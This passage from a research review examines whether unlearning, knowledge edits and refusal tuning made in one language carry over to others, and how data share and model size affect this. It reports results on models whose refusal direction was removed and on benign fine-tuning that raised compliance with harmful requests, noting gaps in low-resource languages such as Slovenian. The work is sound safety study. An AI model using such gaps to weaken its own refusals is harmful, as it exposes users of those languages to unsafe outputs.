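| Perplexity in the first copy | 26.1 | 22.5 |
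| Perplexity in the second copy | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Perplexity of a separate model for the second copy | 25.3 | 48.4 |
| Cosine between token embeddings | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.07 | 0.53 |

With equal shares, the model learned the copies almost as if they were unrelated languages, and did slightly worse than two separate models would have. With unequal shares, it did much better in the rarer copy than a separate model trained on the same text. When Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned it on language-understanding tasks in the first copy, its skills also transferred better to the second.

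The results were similar with ten copies. When one copy made up half of the text, the model reached a lower perplexity in the rarer copies (33.4) than when all ten had equal shares (35.7), even though each rarer copy had only about half as much text as with equal shares. A dominant language apparently leads the model to reuse what it has already learned instead of learning each copy separately.

The gradient cosines bear directly on interventions, because they compare the same content in two languages. Under the approximation used earlier for competing languages, a small step on a passage in language s changes the loss in language t by this fraction of its effect in s:

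(g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖² = cos(g_s, g_t) · ‖g_t‖ / ‖g_s‖.

If the two gradients are equally long, the fraction is 7 percent in the balanced model and 53 percent in the unbalanced one. A dominant language should then make interventions spread further both from it and to it. The two directions differ only if the gradients have different lengths. If the rare copy's gradient were twice as long as the dominant copy's, perhaps because the model had learned the rare copy less well, the fraction would be 106 percent from the dominant copy to the rare one and 27 percent in reverse. Data share could therefore produce an asymmetry like the one between English and Turkish. But Schäfer and colleagues didn't report gradient lengths for the two copies or test any interventions, and unlearning takes many steps.

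The effect on sharing also did not appear with real languages. In a model trained on 90 percent English and 10 percent French, French perplexity was 31.9, compared with 34.1 for a separate French model. It fell to 29.0 when the two languages used the same tokens for identical word fragments. French therefore benefited somewhat from English, though the benefit disappeared with longer training. The model's representations of English sentences and their French translations were no more alike than in a balanced model, and the two languages' gradients were barely more similar.

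### Newer pretraining experiments

Later studies have varied the mixture of real languages, with inconsistent results. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) reports more than 300 training runs in which training on other languages helped a language less as its own share of the data rose. The choice of other languages mattered mainly when that share was small. If interventions work the same way, a language with a small share should be more affected by changes made in other languages, as Bengali was by unlearning in English. But the 2025 study measured gains during training and did not modify any model afterwards.

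*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) compares balanced and unbalanced models that learned facts in several languages. The language of a question accounted for more of the variation in internal representations in the unbalanced model than in the balanced one, roughly the opposite of what happened with copies of English. Models also answered questions across languages more accurately when the two languages shared more vocabulary, with an average correlation of 0.69. Indonesian overlaps with English much more than Hebrew does, which may help explain why Indonesian was such a good source for unlearning in Aya-Expanse.

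Two further studies found that imbalance made little difference. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), models trained on different language mixtures all developed a shared space in their middle layers. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) concludes that unbalanced training text produces representations of grammar that are as general across languages as those from balanced text. It gives this as a reason to expect interventions and edits made in one language to carry over to others. That may hold for grammar, but specific facts seem to be shared much less widely between languages.

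*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on facts. Its experiments inserted invented facts into the pretraining text of an English–Arabic model with 360 million weights and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. Seeing a fact in the other language was worth 0.9 percent as much as seeing it in the language of the test, so roughly a hundred mentions in one language were needed to match one in the other. The figure was 1.9 percent for English and Russian. The bilingual model was still slightly better at predicting text than models trained on either language alone, so training on both languages helped even though few facts transferred between them. Facts that a model learns separately in each language during pretraining may also need to be unlearned separately, whatever each language's share of the training data.

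### An experiment that would isolate data share

A direct test would pretrain models on two copies of English in ratios from 50:50 to 99:1. Each model would see the same invented facts equally often in both copies, to isolate the effect of the language's share. Changing the ratio also changes the amount of text in each copy, so one set of models should keep total training constant and another should keep the amount of text in the rarer copy constant, much as *Double Trouble* (2026) separately matches English exposure and total training. Researchers would then edit or unlearn some of the facts in one copy at a time, stop when the effect there reached a fixed level, and measure propagation and collateral damage in the other copy. At 50:50, the results should be the same whichever copy they intervene in, apart from chance. If data share matters in itself, the results should differ as the ratio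 becomes more unequal, and the difference should reverse when the copies swap shares. Repeating the test with English and Hindi would show whether the effect survives in real languages. Researchers could then hold the ratio fixed and vary the shared vocabulary, using word substitutions like those in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), which improved transfer from a high-resource language to one with little text.

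## How does model size change the answer?

As models get larger, a safety intervention made in one language could spread to others either less or more. Languages compete less for weights in a larger model, so each could have more weights of its own, and a change made in English would tend to stay in English. But a larger model may also form more concepts that all its languages share, and changing one of those would affect every language.

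The two predictions disagree about propagation, but both are compatible with less collateral damage, because extra weights can separate subjects as well as languages. Suppose a small model has one weight for novelists' birthplaces, one for English and one for Swahili, and every question about a novelist depends equally on the birthplace weight and the weight for its language. One larger model has a separate weight for each novelist in each language. Another has one weight per novelist, which it uses in both languages, and one per language that matters half as much. A developer takes a small step towards unlearning Dorrit Kamau's birthplace in English. Under the gradient approximation used earlier, these are the effects on the other questions, as a percentage of the effect on the English question about Kamau:

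| | Kamau, Swahili | Orsini, English | Orsini, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Larger model, separate weights for each language | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger model, shared weight for each novelist | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The intended change spreads further in the last model than in the small one, yet most of the collateral damage is gone. We therefore can't tell which prediction is right from a drop in collateral damage as models grow, and need the Swahili question about Kamau to do so.

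### Do larger models share more between languages?

In 2025, Anthropic measured how much the learned features active on a paragraph overlapped with those active on its translation, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a smaller model. The overlap measure was the same one used for pruning masks. Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features that the smaller model did. The improvement was especially notable between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script from Chinese. If shared features help interventions spread, greater size should help most between languages with different scripts, where knowledge edits have spread worst.

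Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and they may have differed in more than size. Each model's features also come from a separate substitute, so the proportion could depend on how finely each substitute divides up concepts.

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. A neuron, here a row or column of a weight matrix, counts as related to a language if switching it off changes the model's output by at least a set amount on every test sentence in that language. Shared neurons are related to all six languages tested, which range from English to Swahili. All other neurons related to a language are called exclusive to it, which is misleading because the term includes even a neuron that five of the six languages need. Each group made up roughly 0.3 percent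 of a model's neurons.

Among models of similar size in the same series, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose with each generation, for example from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. The shared neurons also became more important. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the damage per neuron,

Importance = (ΔPPL_shared / n_shared) / (ΔPPL_exclusive / n_exclusive),

where ΔPPL is the rise in perplexity when a group of n neurons is switched off. The two groups mattered about equally in the Qwen1.5 models. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more.

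Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it makes this contrast look larger than loss does. From a starting perplexity of 10, raising the loss by 2 adds 64 to perplexity, while raising it by 7 adds about 11,000. A rise in loss 3.5 times as large therefore produces a rise in perplexity about 170 times as large. The shared neurons clearly matter more in the newer models, but "orders of magnitude" overstates how much more.

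Since this growth occurred among models of similar size, changes in training probably explain most of it. The study has less evidence about size itself. Llama-3.2-1B ranks low, Llama-3.2-3B in the middle and Llama-3.1-8B high on a score based on the importance ratio. That order fits the second prediction, but the largest model comes from a different release. Chen and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test larger models.

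Better performance in other languages is weaker evidence of sharing, because larger models perform better in every language. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) separates sharing from this general improvement by comparing a model's accuracy in other languages with its accuracy in the source language. Within the Gemma-3 family, this relative measure improved much more slowly with size than raw accuracy. Four models with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights reached 50 to 80 percent of their source-language accuracy in other languages. Longpre and colleagues also found that transfer between languages that help each other rises only modestly with size.

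### Teaching something new in one language

In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts learned in one language transfer to others. They trained each model on documents in one of five languages about films, songs and sports results that appeared at least six months after the models' training data ended. They then asked multiple-choice questions in all five languages. The transfer score is the share of the questions a model answers correctly in the training language that it also answers correctly in another language. Adding facts differs from editing or unlearning them, but it is also a change made in one language that may not reach the others.

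Larger models scored higher in every family, although the gains shrank as size increased. The gains were clear for films and sports, while music scores were high at every size. Some of the music questions may be too easy. One asks which theme recurs in a song's lyrics, and a model might guess that without having learned anything. A correct guess in both languages counts as transfer, and larger models probably guess better, so the score may overstate the benefit of size.

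Differences between families were also large. Among models of similar size, average transfer ranged from 57 percent in OLMo-2-7B to 75 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

Differences in models' starting ability can also be mistaken for effects of size. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) applied the same English-only reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, multilingual scores rose more in the smaller model, which had more room to improve. On the harder AIME competition problems, the larger model ended with higher scores. The study concludes that transfer depended on the model's initial strength and the difficulty of the test, and not on size alone. In unlearning, by contrast, a larger model may start out knowing more in Swahili and so have more to lose.

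### The same safety tuning at 8 and 70 billion weights

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) provides the widest comparison of model sizes for one of the interventions covered here. The researchers used DPO to teach refusal to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and tested them on harmful requests in 12 European languages. Both models started as public versions with the refusal direction already removed. These versions complied with most harmful requests, so most refusals after tuning must have come from the new training.

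The English training set had 2,889 examples, and the other sets had 2,889 per language. The table gives average compliance rates in percent. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Languages used for tuning | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource |
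|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English tuning removed 94 percent of the compliance in low-resource languages in the smaller model and 87 percent in the larger one. Most of the difference came from Slovenian and Slovak. The larger model still complied with 19.8 percent of requests in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak, compared with 2.1 and 3.6 percent for the smaller model. With all twelve languages in the training data, the larger model did much better than the smaller one. This pattern fits the first prediction if a larger model keeps languages more separate and so benefits more from examples in each.

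But the two starting models differed in more than size. They came from separate releases, so the earlier removal of refusals may have affected them differently. The larger model had also written the harmful answers that the training data marked as worse, so it was trained to avoid its own answers, while the smaller one was trained to avoid another model's.

Oddly, the smaller model's compliance in low-resource languages was higher after training on all twelve languages than after training on English alone, even though the twelve included those languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced set gave the lowest rates for both models, but their table shows that it gave the smaller model the highest overall average of the four sets. If adding relevant data can nearly double a compliance rate, a 6-point gap between two model sizes is weak evidence that size has an effect.

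### Harmless fine-tuning at different sizes

The experiments on harmless fine-tuning by Hawkins and colleagues cover a narrower range of sizes but include three model families. Compliance with harmful requests shifted less in the models with 3 to 4 billion weights than in those with 1 billion or fewer. But results from the smaller model in a family poorly predicted those from the larger one. For example, non-English tuning generally had opposite effects on English refusals in the two Gemma-3 models.

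They also report that sensitivity to a language's resource level decreases with size within a family. They correlated resource level with the change in compliance after tuning across the nine languages:

| Family | Tested in the tuning language: smaller model | Tested in the tuning language: larger model | Tested in English: smaller model | Tested in English: larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
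| Llama-3.2 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The decrease appears in all three families when the test is in the tuning language, but only in Gemma when the test is in English. The correlations are very uncertain because they are based on nine languages, and none of these differences between sizes is large enough to rule out chance.

A small follow-up used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights, tuned in English or Hindi with the gentler adapter setting. As in the smaller models, compliance rose in Llama and generally fell in Qwen. But English tuning weakened English refusals more than Hindi tuning did in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas it weakened them less in Llama-3.2-1B with the same setting.

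### Newer generations are not simply larger models

Lizzo and Heck compared successive generations of models and described an obvious boost in unlearning across languages. Most of the improvement is in how much utility the models kept after unlearning. The table combines their results for UNLEARN over the 20 pairs of different languages or scripts tested in each model. Utility is relative to the same model before unlearning.

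| | Pairs that passed the forgetting test | Average utility kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 9 | 76 |
| Llama 4 | 9 or 10 | 86 |
| Mixtral | 5 | 40 |
| Magistral | 6 | 63 |

The count for Llama 4 is uncertain because the paper's tables give different forget quality scores for the model when it unlearns in romanized Hindi and is tested in Devanagari. One table gives 0.285, which passes, and two give about 0.085, which fails.

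The scores for the other pair of models need checking too. In all nine combinations of English, Spanish and Italian, Magistral's forget quality is exactly 0.010 higher than Mixtral's. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

At face value, unlearning did less collateral damage in the newer models, while forgetting spread about as widely as before. But a new generation also brings different training data and architecture and better coverage of some languages, any of which could explain this. Llama 4, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike Llama 3. Before unlearning, Mixtral's utility in Chinese was 0.05, compared with 0.53 for Magistral. Chen and colleagues' results also show that sharing can rise from one generation to the next when model size stays the same.

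### What a test of size must hold fixed

Most editing and unlearning studies use dense models (which apply all their weights to every token) with about 4 to 9 billion weights, almost certainly far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. *CLM-Bench* used models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and Sun and colleagues used three with 6 to 8 billion. Limited computing power forced Xiang and colleagues to scale down their experiments on a model with 9 billion.

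Comparing results across these studies wouldn't show the effect of size, because model family can matter more. On one of the two datasets in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, AlphaEdit's English edits spread to Chinese far better in Gemma-3-4B than in Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice as large.

A proper test would need models of different sizes trained on the same text, with the same language proportions and tokenizer. Every model should also know the target facts about equally well in each language before the intervention.

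The strength of the intervention is harder to match. One measure is the length of the weight change relative to the length of the original weights, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, where length is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If a typical weight is 0.02, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a length of 20 and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has a length of 80. A change of length 1 is therefore 5 percent of the first matrix's length and 1.25 percent of the second's.

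The same training settings may not produce the same relative change in models of different sizes. An adapter of rank r on a square matrix with d rows has 2rd trainable numbers, while the matrix has d², so the ratio is 2r/d. At rank 16, which Guo and colleagues used, this is 3.2 percent for a matrix with 1,000 rows and 0.8 percent for one with 4,000. The smaller safety shifts that Hawkins and colleagues found in larger models could therefore be partly due to a relatively weaker intervention. Depth raises a similar issue for knowledge edits, since AlphaEdit changed five of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and five layers would be a smaller part of a much deeper model.

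Equal relative changes may still have unequal effects in the source language. Researchers should therefore also compare models once each has forgotten the same proportion of the target facts in that language, much as Skow and colleagues did with their stopping rule. If the two comparisons disagreed, the apparent effect of size would depend on how the researchers matched the interventions.

Researchers would need to test the target facts and closely related facts in every language at each model size. If forgetting of the target facts spread further across languages in larger models while damage to related facts shrank, that would favour shared concepts over separate weights for each language. If both the forgetting and the damage shrank outside the source language as models grew, even with equal forgetting within it, that would favour separate weights.
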